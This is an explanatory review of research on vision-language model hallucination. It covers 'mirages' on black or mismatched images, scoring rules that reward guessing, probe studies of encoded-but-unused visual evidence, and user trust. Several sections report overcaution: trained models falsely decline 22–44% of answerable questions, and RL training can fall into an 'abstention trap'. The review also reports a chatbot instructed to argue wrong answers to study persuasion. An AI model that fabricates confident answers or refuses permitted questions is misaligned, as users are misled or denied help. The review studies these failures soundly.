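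The mirage rate was 45.0% to 88.2% before training and 2.9% to 18.1% after it, and it fell in all 15 training runs. The averages over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the errors remained:

| Image shown | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

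GPT-5.5 classified the responses, mostly from automatic captions of the images. When people labelled a sample of 420 responses, they agreed with only about 60% of GPT-5.5's mirage labels. The human labels still imply that the mirage rate fell from 39% to 12% on the questions used for this check, compared with 45% to 14% under GPT-5.5's labels. The training also transferred to MMStar, a separate benchmark, where mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy barely changed.

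Ahmed and colleagues then retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of examples to find out which ones mattered:

| Training examples | Mirages | Correct images declined | Accuracy on correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Correct and black images | 61.1% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct images, with generic refusals | 77.3% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
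| All four versions | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

The generic refusals paired a correct image with a question that no picture could answer, such as when it was taken, and used the same declining sentence as the main experiment. The model learned the sentence but still answered most questions about black and wrong images. Two further runs gave similar results. The model had to be trained on examples where the image was the reason to decline. Pairing questions with wrong images at random worked about as well as choosing the images carefully (5.8%).

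Training on correct images alone more than doubled the mirage rate, as one would expect if ordinary training teaches models to answer even when the image shows nothing. Part of the rise probably comes from how short the target answers were. Half were no more than three tokens long, which leaves no room to say that the picture is black. Telling the original model to answer directly, without any training, similarly raised its mirage rate to 89.9%.

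### A theorem about a different objective

The full training recipe had an earlier stage, meant to address the first part of the argument by making it costly to ignore the image. The theory behind it defines the advantage of an image v as how much more likely it makes the right answer than a blank image does:

advantage(v) = log p(answer | question, v) − log p(answer | question, blank)

A contrastive loss then rewards the model for giving the correct image a larger advantage than K − 1 wrong ones. A model that ignores images gives all K images the same advantage, so its loss is log K. Ahmed and colleagues prove that no such model can minimise the combined loss if the image adds some information.

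The theorem shows less than it appears to. Under the same condition, a model that ignores the image also fails to minimise the ordinary loss, because ignoring the image adds I(A; V | Q) to that loss. Another part of the theorem caps the contrastive loss's penalty for ignoring the image at the same quantity. If the image adds only 0.08 bits, the contrastive loss adds a penalty of at most another 0.08 bits, multiplied by the weight the developer gives it.

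They also did not use this loss in the main experiment, where the first stage matched images with questions and ignored the answers. They trained with the theorem's version only in a preliminary study, where it lowered the mirage rate from 75.9% to 71.8% on a stricter count. The blank-image term in that version is the same for every candidate and cancels out, so the loss doesn't train the model how to respond to a blank image. The version used in the main experiment raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6% when applied alone. In the preliminary study, adding it before the examples of declining made no measurable difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models need examples of declining, but little evidence that a small I(A; V | Q) causes mirages.

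### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Scoring can push models in the same direction. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with any chance of being right should guess. A version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

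Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Under accuracy scoring, answering earns p on average and declining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for answering becomes:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 75% means a penalty of 3 (the paper's text says 2, which does not fit its own formula). The average scores for answering are then:

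| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Declining scores 0 in every column, so a model with 60% confidence in its answer should answer under the first two schemes and decline under the third.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

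A scoring rule affects a model only if developers act on the scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the argument, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning, where the score can serve as the reward, and experiments on text models support this link. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), training on unanswerable questions improved abstention more than using a bigger model.

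### What carries over to images

The scoring argument applies equally to VLMs because it depends only on the chance of being right. Multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMMU-Pro give a correct guess made without the image the same credit as a correct answer based on it. The models that Ahmed and colleagues trained show how much the scoring rule can matter. On correct images, the version trained only on those images got 56.2% right and 43.8% wrong. The version trained to decline got 51.8% right, declined 22.2% and got about 26% wrong. The first model has higher accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per error, it scores about 12 points per 100 questions and the second scores about 26.

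Kalai and colleagues also have a theory of why errors arise, though only some of it applies to images. They show that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling them from invalid ones, and that a model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate on a matched test. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, this implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

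The birthday result doesn't apply to a photograph of a table, because the model can check the image for a fork and doesn't have to rely on a memorised fact. A closer comparison is miscounting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". "Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes that error to a model poorly suited to the task, since a reasoning model that spelled the word out got it right. The link between producing and classifying should still hold. If a model can't tell whether "there is a fork" is true of a photograph, it will sometimes say so wrongly. But this would happen whether the encoder lost the information that there was no fork or the decoder ignored it, so the result doesn't help to choose between those explanations.

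### The cost of false abstention

A model that declines everything never hallucinates, so any gain in abstention has to be weighed against the answerable questions the model declines. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of correct images across four runs that differed only in random seed. The runs with the fewest mirages declined the most. One run of InternVL3-8B cut mirages to 2.9% but declined 44.3% of correct images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

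Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often images are missing or wrong. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests have a bad image, with the same mix of problems as in the test. Based on Qwen's average results, training would prevent about 36 mirages (from 45 to 9) and cause about 1,200 extra refusals, or 34 for each mirage prevented. That might be acceptable if the mirage is a diagnosis of melanoma and the refusal only makes someone upload the photograph again, but it would not be worthwhile for an app that identifies houseplants.

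Training to decline led the model to falsely refuse 22% of questions, but lowered accuracy by only about 4 points compared with training on correct images alone. If its other answers stayed much the same, it would have got most of the refused questions wrong anyway. Developers can also adjust the balance between false abstention and mirages after training. In one run, making the first word of the refusal less likely cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from about 6% to 10%.

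The two kinds of error also seem to share a cause. In the preliminary study, the model tended to decline the correct image more often in domains where it also answered more often about a wrong image from the same domain (a rank correlation of 0.82, though from only ten domains). It declined 49% of correct pathology images but none of the photographs containing text. A model that can't tell one tissue sample from another will make both mistakes, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

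Asking a model to be careful can sharply reduce its accuracy on questions it should answer. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) told LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B to refuse when the evidence was insufficient. On UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images, correct refusals rose from 33.2% to 93.8%, but accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 6.1%. Adjusting a few internal features linked to answering and declining gave a better balance, with 50.3% correct refusals and 31.5% accuracy. On another benchmark, this method worked better when the question didn't fit the image than when the right option was missing from the list. Thresholds on the model's own uncertainty outperformed it when the option was missing, so a method that helps a model decline for one reason may not help with another.

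Reinforcement learning can overshoot in the same way. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in a text model with 8 billion parameters, trained with fixed rewards for right answers, refusals and errors. The training method compares several attempts at the same question. Early on, many sets of attempts contain only errors and refusals, so refusals score best, and the model may settle on refusing before it has found any right answers. Once every attempt is a refusal, the attempts no longer differ and learning stops. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, tries to avoid this by giving a smaller reward for refusing questions the model could probably answer, and by penalising refusals when they become too common.

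### Why models say "yes"

Yes-bias is a tendency to answer "yes" to yes/no questions whatever the image shows. LLaVA, for example, answered "yes" to 99% of adversarial POPE questions. The usual explanation is that people and models writing questions about a picture for instruction data mostly ask about what is in it, so "yes" is usually right. A model trained on such data would favour "yes" before it took the image into account. Accuracy scoring cannot explain the bias, because guessing "no" scores just as well on a balanced test.

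LRV-Instruction was an early attempt to correct this by adding questions about absent objects, where the right response is to reject the premise. These examples did not teach models to notice a missing image. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on LRV-Instruction for the same length of time as on their own data, it produced mirages 73.9% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the original model.

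Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, offer a rival explanation. They point out that the case for unbalanced data has been tentative, and look instead at attention to the system tokens, the fixed material before the image in the model's input. These tokens carry little information, but earlier studies found that they often receive over 70% of all attention. In the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers, Chan and colleagues redistributed all of this attention to the image and the question, in proportion to what each already had. If the system tokens had 70%, the image 20% and the question 10%, the image would end up with 67% and the question with 33%.

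| Benchmark | Correct share of "yes" | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% | 59.6% | 45.6% | 53.3% |
| Winoground | 50.0% | 95.4% | 75.4% | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| POPE, adversarial | 50.0% | 57.9% | 45.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| POPE, random | 50.0% | 49.7% | 42.0% | 90.4% | 88.7% |
| MME | 50.0% | 42.3% | 29.0% | 79.0% | 72.8% |

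Redirecting all the freed system attention to the question gave 58.0% accuracy on HallusionBench, compared with 51.5% when it all went to the image. This is more evidence against the idea that models hallucinate mainly because they attend too little to the image. Removing the system attention without redirecting it had almost no effect.

Chan and colleagues think attention to system tokens makes the model rely on a coarse impression of its input, which is enough to recognise a landmark (a typical MME task) but not to check a detail. The results also fit a simpler explanation. The change made "yes" answers less common on every benchmark, but improved accuracy only where the model had been answering "yes" too often. Any change that made "no" more likely might have much the same effect, just as VCD raised some POPE scores by making "yes" more likely.

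The attention and data explanations are compatible. Chan and colleagues describe the attention pattern as a habit learned in training, and training data full of "yes" answers could have taught it. Their main results come from one older model and cover only one-word answers, and they say hallucinations in longer text may have other causes.

### Does this explain invented details?

Ahmed and colleagues' experiment supports only their claim that models lack practice with missing and mismatched images. Noticing that an image is missing is a different task from noticing that a fork is missing from a photographed table, and ordinary training includes plenty of photographs of tables.

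Ahmed and colleagues' results on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to check whether a model's answers depend on the image, suggest that the two problems are largely separate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 56.2% of the questions correctly before the training that removed most mirages and 56.7% after. The uncertainty ranges from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 4, so a modest benefit is possible. They did not count invented objects in captions.

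The argument about I(A; V | Q) could also apply to each word of a description. If nine in ten training captions that began "a plate of food with broccoli and a" continued with "fork", a model could predict that word without the image, with the same small increase in loss as in the yes/no example. Zhao and colleagues' finding that the image affects later words less than earlier ones is consistent with this. But they measured how much the model used the image, which may be less than the image could have helped.

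The scoring argument can also be extended to image descriptions by treating each detail as a small question that the model may answer or skip. If a grader rewards detail without checking it, the model should mention a fork whenever there is any chance of one. If each false detail loses t/(1 − t) points, the model should mention the fork only when it is more than t confident. CHAIR, by contrast, penalises false objects and gives nothing for true ones, so the safest caption under CHAIR alone is a very short one. Kalai and colleagues fit open-ended answers into their theory by counting any response that contains a falsehood as an error, though they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural. They did not test the idea on image descriptions. A direct test would be to train the same VLM with different penalties per false detail and count the details it invents under each.

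## Is the visual evidence missing, or present and unused?

When a VLM reports a fork on a table that has none, it may never have encoded the evidence it needed (a representation failure), or it may have encoded that evidence and still answered wrongly (a utilisation failure). The encoder view implies that most hallucinations are representation failures, while the language-prior view implies that most are utilisation failures. The argument about training rewards also fits utilisation failures, because a model might internally represent that it can't answer a question and still answer it.

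The two sides predict different results from probes. Suppose a probe can read an object's colour from a model's activations when the model names the colour correctly. On images where the model names the wrong colour, the probe should do much worse if representation failures dominate, but about as well if utilisation failures dominate. In the second case, strengthening the evidence inside the decoder should also correct many of the errors.

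Whether visual evidence counts as "encoded" depends on the classifier used to look for it. A photograph's pixels contain everything the photograph shows, so a powerful enough classifier could find the evidence needed to avoid almost any error. Researchers therefore use simple classifiers, called probes, but their results still depend partly on which probe they choose.

### Testing the encoder on its own

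In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder alone on the questions from POPE's random version that the full model had answered wrongly. They compared each image's vector with the vector of a sentence such as "A photo of a fork" and used the similarity to judge whether the object was there. The encoder was right on 83.0% of these questions. *NoLan* concludes that object hallucinations come mainly from the decoder's language priors.

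The paper's own figures weaken this claim. The encoder's accuracy, precision (83.7%) and recall (98.3%) imply that in about 82 of every 100 failures, the object was in the image and LLaVA wrongly answered "no", which is an error but not a hallucination. In the other 18, LLaVA said that an absent object was present, and the encoder was right about only 3 of them. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 82%, almost as much as the encoder did.

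The experiment doesn't show that the evidence was missing either. Measuring an image vector's similarity to a caption is a crude test of what the vector contains, and Koishigarina and colleagues used probes to recover details from CLIP's image vectors that caption matching missed.

Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's answer probabilities with and without the image. The KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged 0.46 when the answer was wrong and 1.20 when it was right. Wrong answers therefore depended less on the image. But both explanations predict this, since a decoder relies on its prior whether the visual evidence is missing or present but unused.

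### Models shown a blue banana

A cleaner test is to change one visible fact and keep the question the same. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 493 pictures of objects in an unusual colour, such as a blue banana. Each picture was paired with a normal version. Depending on the model, the colour shown was favoured over the expected one in 58% to 96% of cases.

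The activations for the blue banana and the yellow one were about as different when the model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it answered correctly. The average difference was 0.81 to 1.20 times as large for successes as for failures, and in most models successes and failures were statistically indistinguishable on this measure. If weak encoding caused the failures, the activations should have been more similar when the model was wrong.

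Probes gave a similar result, with an AUROC above 0.86 in every model only a tenth of the way through the network. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probe confidence was almost the same whether the model answered correctly or not. This is good evidence that the models usually encode the blue even when they answer "yellow". However, the probes may have detected something that accompanies the altered colour, such as traces of editing. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test.

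They also report that the final gap between the two colours' logits predicted which models did best, with a correlation of 0.85 across seven models, while encoding strength did not. The first result is close to true by definition, because they counted a success whenever the true colour had the higher final logit.

To test cause and effect, they used activation patching on nine models. While a model processed the blue banana, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from the yellow banana. This changed between 60% and 84% of answers from the true colour to the expected one. Replacing only the visual tokens' activations produced most of this effect, whereas replacing only the text tokens' activations changed at most 2% of answers.

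So the correct answers depend on the colour information in the visual tokens. We can learn little from the experiment about the wrong answers, because it replaces evidence of blue with evidence of yellow, and any model that uses colour at all should then answer "yellow". No answer changed from "yellow" to "blue", but the replacement contained no evidence of blue.

Steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations as it runs, comes closer to testing the failures. In three models, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction that separates altered pictures from normal ones. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by at most 3.8 points, from 83.6% to 87.4% for InternVL2. The best setting for each model removed between 15% and 29% of its errors. These gains are smaller than one might hope if the evidence is present in nearly every failure. But the vector is an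 average difference over many objects and colours, so it can't specify the colour of a particular banana.

### Counting the two kinds of failure

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated what share of errors are utilisation failures. They showed LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about 6,000 photographs and asked about the colour, material or shape of objects, giving a list of possible answers. Their probe, VELens, applies the logit lens to the visual tokens that cover the object. For a red traffic light, it measures at each layer how many of the other colour words rank below "red", and a small classifier combines these scores. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. The best combination of the two probes had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

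The probes detected evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. If the probes were perfect, these would be the shares of utilisation failures. To allow for imperfect probes, Veikherman and colleagues derived bounds from two altered versions of each image, one with noise over the object and one with blurred surroundings that make the object stand out. Let d be the share of errors in which the probes detect the evidence in the original image, d₋ the share with the noisy version and d₊ the share with the emphasised one. The true share of utilisation failures, μ, then satisfies:

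1 − (1 − d)/(1 − d₋) ≤ μ ≤ d/d₊

Suppose a model makes 100 errors. The probes detect the evidence in 80 of them, but in only 30 after noise is added to the images. The lower bound on utilisation failures assumes that when the evidence is missing, the probes find nothing at least as often as they do on the noisy images, which is 70% of the time. If m errors are representation failures, at least 0.7m of them must be among the 20 errors where the probes found nothing. So m is at most 20/0.7, or about 29, and at least 71 errors are utilisation failures.

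The upper bound assumes that the probes detect evidence that is present at least 90% of the time, which is their detection rate on the emphasised images. If there are u utilisation failures, the probes detect at least 0.9u of them. They detected 80 in total, so u is at most 80/0.9, or about 89.

With the real data, the lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. These bounds depend heavily on the assumption about missing evidence. Veikherman and colleagues consider that assumption conservative, and moderate noise leaves the object recognisable, so some detections on noisy images are probably correct. But the probes could also raise more false alarms on real errors than on noisy images, because they might, for example, predict "red" from the shape of a fire engine, which noise would partly hide.

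The published figures imply that the probes detected evidence in about 31% of the noisy images for LLaVA and 23% for Qwen. The formula guarantees that most errors are utilisation failures only if the false-alarm rate on real errors is no higher than about 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen, so the conclusion is safer for LLaVA.

Some of the errors may also reflect questionable labels. To shorten the list of answers, the researchers merged the dataset's categories, which turned "off white" into "grey" and "octagonal" into "triangular". A model that calls an off-white wall white is therefore marked wrong. The probes were trained on the merged labels, so they may detect "grey" in the same wall, and the error would then be wrongly counted as a utilisation failure.

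To check their diagnosis, Veikherman and colleagues scaled up the models' attention to the object about sevenfold. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had detected evidence and 12% of those where they had not. It also made about 5% of the correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate where evidence was detected supports the diagnosis. But three quarters of the supposed utilisation failures remained, so either the decoder could not use that evidence or extra attention is a poor way to make it do so.

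Dividing failures into two kinds also assumes that the image alone can answer the question. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (*Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, 2026) asked four models questions that need outside knowledge, such as where a pictured insect is native. They checked whether each model recognised the subject, then whether it could answer when the question named the subject.

| Outcome, as a share of all questions | Famous people, places, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
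|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 9–23% | 6–26% |
| Recognised it, but answered correctly only when the question named it | 14–21% | 13–21% |
| Recognised it, but answered wrongly even when the question named it | 37–38% | 51–64% |

These categories describe how the models behaved on the tests and don't establish causes. A model could pass the recognition check, for example, by identifying the species only roughly. Still, the largest group of errors seems to come from missing knowledge, which neither a better encoder nor better use of the image would supply.

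### When a readable signal misleads

The most serious challenge to the probe studies is that a model's answers may not depend on the information a probe can read. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, a task on which guessing would score 50%. They measured how well a probe could read the answer from the activations, and how well the model did when a plain grey image replaced the photograph.

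| Question | Probe | Model, real image | Model, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

On the above-or-below questions, steering shifted the model's guesses without making it use the image. The results at first looked like a clear utilisation failure, because the probe read the answer almost perfectly, the model did little better than chance, and steering raised its accuracy from 59% to 79%. But the same steering gained 19 points with a grey image, compared with 21 with the photograph. A mismatched photograph also left the model's accuracy almost unchanged. The pattern for these questions recurred in every capable model among the fourteen tested.

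A fixed habit of answering "above" can't explain the probe's 94% accuracy, although Liao and colleagues conclude that this habit is what the probe detected. About 69% of the correct answers were "below", so no constant answer could score more than that. The probe must have detected something that varied between questions. This could have been the objects named in the text, since a lamp is usually above a table, or it could have been the photograph. Running the probe on activations from grey images would help to tell which. If the signal came from the photograph, these questions would be cases of utilisation failure after all.

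The model made another kind of error on the questions about depth. It did worse with the photograph than without it, so the visual evidence was present and the model used it, but drew the wrong conclusion. The same model judged depth correctly on other benchmarks, which suggests that it misinterpreted what "in front" means from the camera's viewpoint.

The blue-banana probes withstand this challenge fairly well. Both versions of a picture come with the same question, so the question's wording can't reveal the colour. The patching results also withstand it, though they concern correct answers. The steering gains are hard to interpret without a blank-image control.

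VELens partly avoids this problem because in both of its models the visual tokens come before the question and can't draw on its wording. Heavy noise over the object also cut the detection rate on LLaVA's errors from 86.5% to 10.4%, so the probes do respond to the image. It is less certain that the decoder could have used the information they detected. The best evidence that it sometimes could is that correction succeeded more often where VELens had detected evidence, and that Vankadaru and DuTell reversed overrides by amplifying attention heads.

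### Evidence that something is absent

The banana and the traffic light are in the picture, whereas a model that hallucinates an object reports something that isn't. A single patch of an image can show that something is red, but to rule out a fork, a model has to check the whole table. Results about colours and materials therefore may not carry over to invented objects. Veikherman and colleagues describe how VELens could handle questions about whether an object is present, but they tested it only on attributes of objects that were there.

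The evidence on absent objects is thin and conflicting. In Ren and colleagues' test, CLIP made the same error as LLaVA on about 85% of the absent objects that LLaVA reported as present, which suggests that the visual representation is at fault. But better encoders removed only a minority of such errors, and Wang and colleagues found that when LLaVA reported a phone that wasn't there, the image patch it attended to did not decode as "phone".

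Some methods use a model's internal signals to detect invented objects in its captions. If they worked by comparing each word with the image, their success would suggest that the model had encoded the object's absence. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these methods on captions from six models. The best had an average AUROC of 0.813. A rule that ignored the image and scored each object only by how late it appeared in the caption reached 0.797.

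Chen and colleagues then deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it earlier in the caption. Scores from four of the five methods that use internal activations or attention fell, as if the object had become less likely to be invented. They compared this with the effect of replacing the sentences with uninformative text, and attributed over 90% of the fall in the two attention-based methods to the object's position, which suggests those methods had mostly learned that invented objects tend to appear late in captions.

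In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would hallucinate. Across eight models and 10,000 questions, the average AUROC was 0.69 for probes on the encoder's features and 0.87 for probes on the decoder's activations at the end of the question. The decoder probes' higher score may partly reflect which kinds of questions the models tend to get wrong, because the encoder's features contain nothing about the question and a probe on them can't distinguish hard questions from easy ones. The gap therefore doesn't establish that hallucination starts in the decoder.

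### Models that register a problem and answer anyway

Unanswerable questions offer another way to look for information that models have but don't use. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) wrote questions about ordinary photographs that didn't contain the evidence needed to answer them, and mixed these with answerable questions. They removed questions whose wording revealed whether they could be answered. They then had models either answer normally or judge whether the question was answerable.

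| Models | Unanswerable questions declined, answering normally | Unanswerable questions identified, when asked to judge | Answerable questions rejected, when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 31.6% |

The models could often identify a bad question when asked to, but they seldom declined one on their own. The gap between the two rates overstates how well they can tell bad questions from good ones, because asking also made them reject many good questions. When answering normally, they declined at most 2% of good questions on average.

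He and Chen found a direction in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's activations that separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, even when the model was answering normally. But this signal may be specific to how they built their questions, since the detector they trained on it had an AUROC of only about 0.57 on two other benchmarks.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) found a signal that transferred better, at least within simulated physics. Each of its 1,404 pairs of tests has one video in which the model can work out what happened and one in which it can't, for example because a wall hides a collision. When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, 16 models declined to answer between 3% and 49% of the unanswerable questions. Telling models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 30% to 83%.

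Probes trained on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations for one type of unanswerable question had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.91 on other types. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the best layer for each test was chosen using the test data. The probes did almost as well on only the questions where the model had made up an answer, so its activations often distinguished the two videos even when its response did not.

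Pramono and colleagues then steered the models along the direction that separates unanswerable videos from answerable ones. When the prompt invited "I don't know", this raised Qwen's abstention rate on answerable videos from 11% to 54%. Without the invitation, Qwen's rate rose only from 0% to 1%, while LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B's rose from 13% to 50%. Because these videos were answerable, the added refusals were errors. The results still show that the signal can influence whether a model declines to answer, though in Qwen this influence depends largely on the prompt.

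This supports the view that training favours answering over declining. It doesn't settle the case of the fork, where the question can be answered and the right answer is "no".

### An experiment on the missing fork

A direct test would use pairs of photographs of the same table from the same position, one with a fork and one without. Researchers would ask a VLM whether each photograph contains a fork and set aside the fork-free ones where it says "yes". They would then train a simple probe on other pairs to detect forks from the visual tokens, before the decoder has processed them. Because the photographs in each pair differ only in the fork, the probe could not succeed by recognising a dinner table.

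If most invented forks occur because the model fails to use visual evidence it has, the probe should classify the photographs where the model invented a fork as "no fork" about as reliably as those where it did not. If the probe also gets the invented-fork photographs wrong, the evidence is either missing or in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

Retraining the decoder would help to show whether the visual evidence is missing or present and unused. Researchers would freeze the encoder and projector, train only the decoder on pairs of photographs, and test the model on photographs of new tables and of objects not used in training. The model would have to stop reporting forks that aren't there while still reporting real ones, and its accuracy should fall to chance on grey images. Researchers would also train a second copy of the model, changing only the encoder.

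If training the decoder alone removed most of the invented forks, the evidence must already have been in the visual tokens. If training the encoder worked but training the decoder did not, the evidence was more likely missing. Success with the encoder would be ambiguous without the decoder result, because a clearer signal could also help a decoder that had been giving the evidence too little weight.

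## The view that hallucinations cost AI systems their users' trust

Technical papers on hallucination often begin by saying that it makes models unreliable and damages their credibility. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, says that understanding these failures is critical to making VLMs more reliable in safety-critical applications. Researchers can measure a model's reliability with a benchmark, but to learn whether people trust it less they would have to ask them, and few have. In *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues draw on their earlier survey, *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models* (2025), to report that research on trust in VLMs has concentrated on reducing hallucinations and resisting attacks, and has rarely involved users. One exception they name is a game in which people decided whether to let a VLM estimate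 calories from photographs of food.

If a vision-language model describes a fork that isn't in the image, the user will trust the model less only if they notice the error, blame the model for it and had expected better. This loss of trust matters in practice only if the user also relies on the model less.

### Noticing the error and blaming the system

Some errors are much easier to notice than others. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) gave 40 volunteers 15 seconds to judge whether each AI-written text matched its image. In one example, every participant noticed that the text wrongly called the scene "cloudless", but only 20% noticed a subtler error.

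Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people respond to a chatbot whose answers they can't easily check. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had been wrong 48%. A record of wrong answers made the chatbot less persuasive only when participants learned that the answers were wrong.

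These were hard questions, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% right. Someone looking at a photograph of a table can check for a fork, but people also ask VLMs about things they can't judge for themselves, such as whether a mole looks dangerous. They are then in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

The same experiments suggest that people start with high expectations of chatbots. Reliance was high in the early conversations and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors. In the one experiment that also used human advisers, participants followed the chatbot 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

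A user who notices an error may still not blame the model. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that participants often blamed minor errors on their own camera work. Users may be less likely to blame themselves for hallucinations in text. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) gave 162 people three short stories in which a user catches a chatbot's mistake. The chatbot cites a paper that doesn't exist, gets a booking time wrong, or suggests nursing and teaching to the user because she is a woman. In their comments, 11.8% of participants blamed the user for the wrong booking time, but only 4.1% did so for the invented paper.

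Participants were also less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented paper than after the wrong booking time (p = 0.0016). In the comments, 17.5% expressed distrust after the invented paper and 9.2% after the booking error. But participants were not reliably angrier about the invented paper or more inclined to stop using the chatbot. Because there was only one story of each kind, this is modest evidence that hallucinations reduce trust more than other factual errors do. The stories also leave out the hardest step, which is catching the error, because Alice has already done so.

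### How much trust a few errors cost

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of trust with a betting game. A simulated AI answered 60 questions about made-up facts, so players could not know or look up the answers, and it gave a confidence score with each answer. Players judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the truth. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence scores were usually higher when it was right. For one group, it gave ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more normal ones.

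Players in this group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that saw only normal answers. They also judged the answers correctly less often (78% against 89%). There were about 30 players in each group. The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
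|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

The drop in bets after a single confident error could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.24). Bets were lower with three errors and lower still with five, but fell no further with seven or nine.

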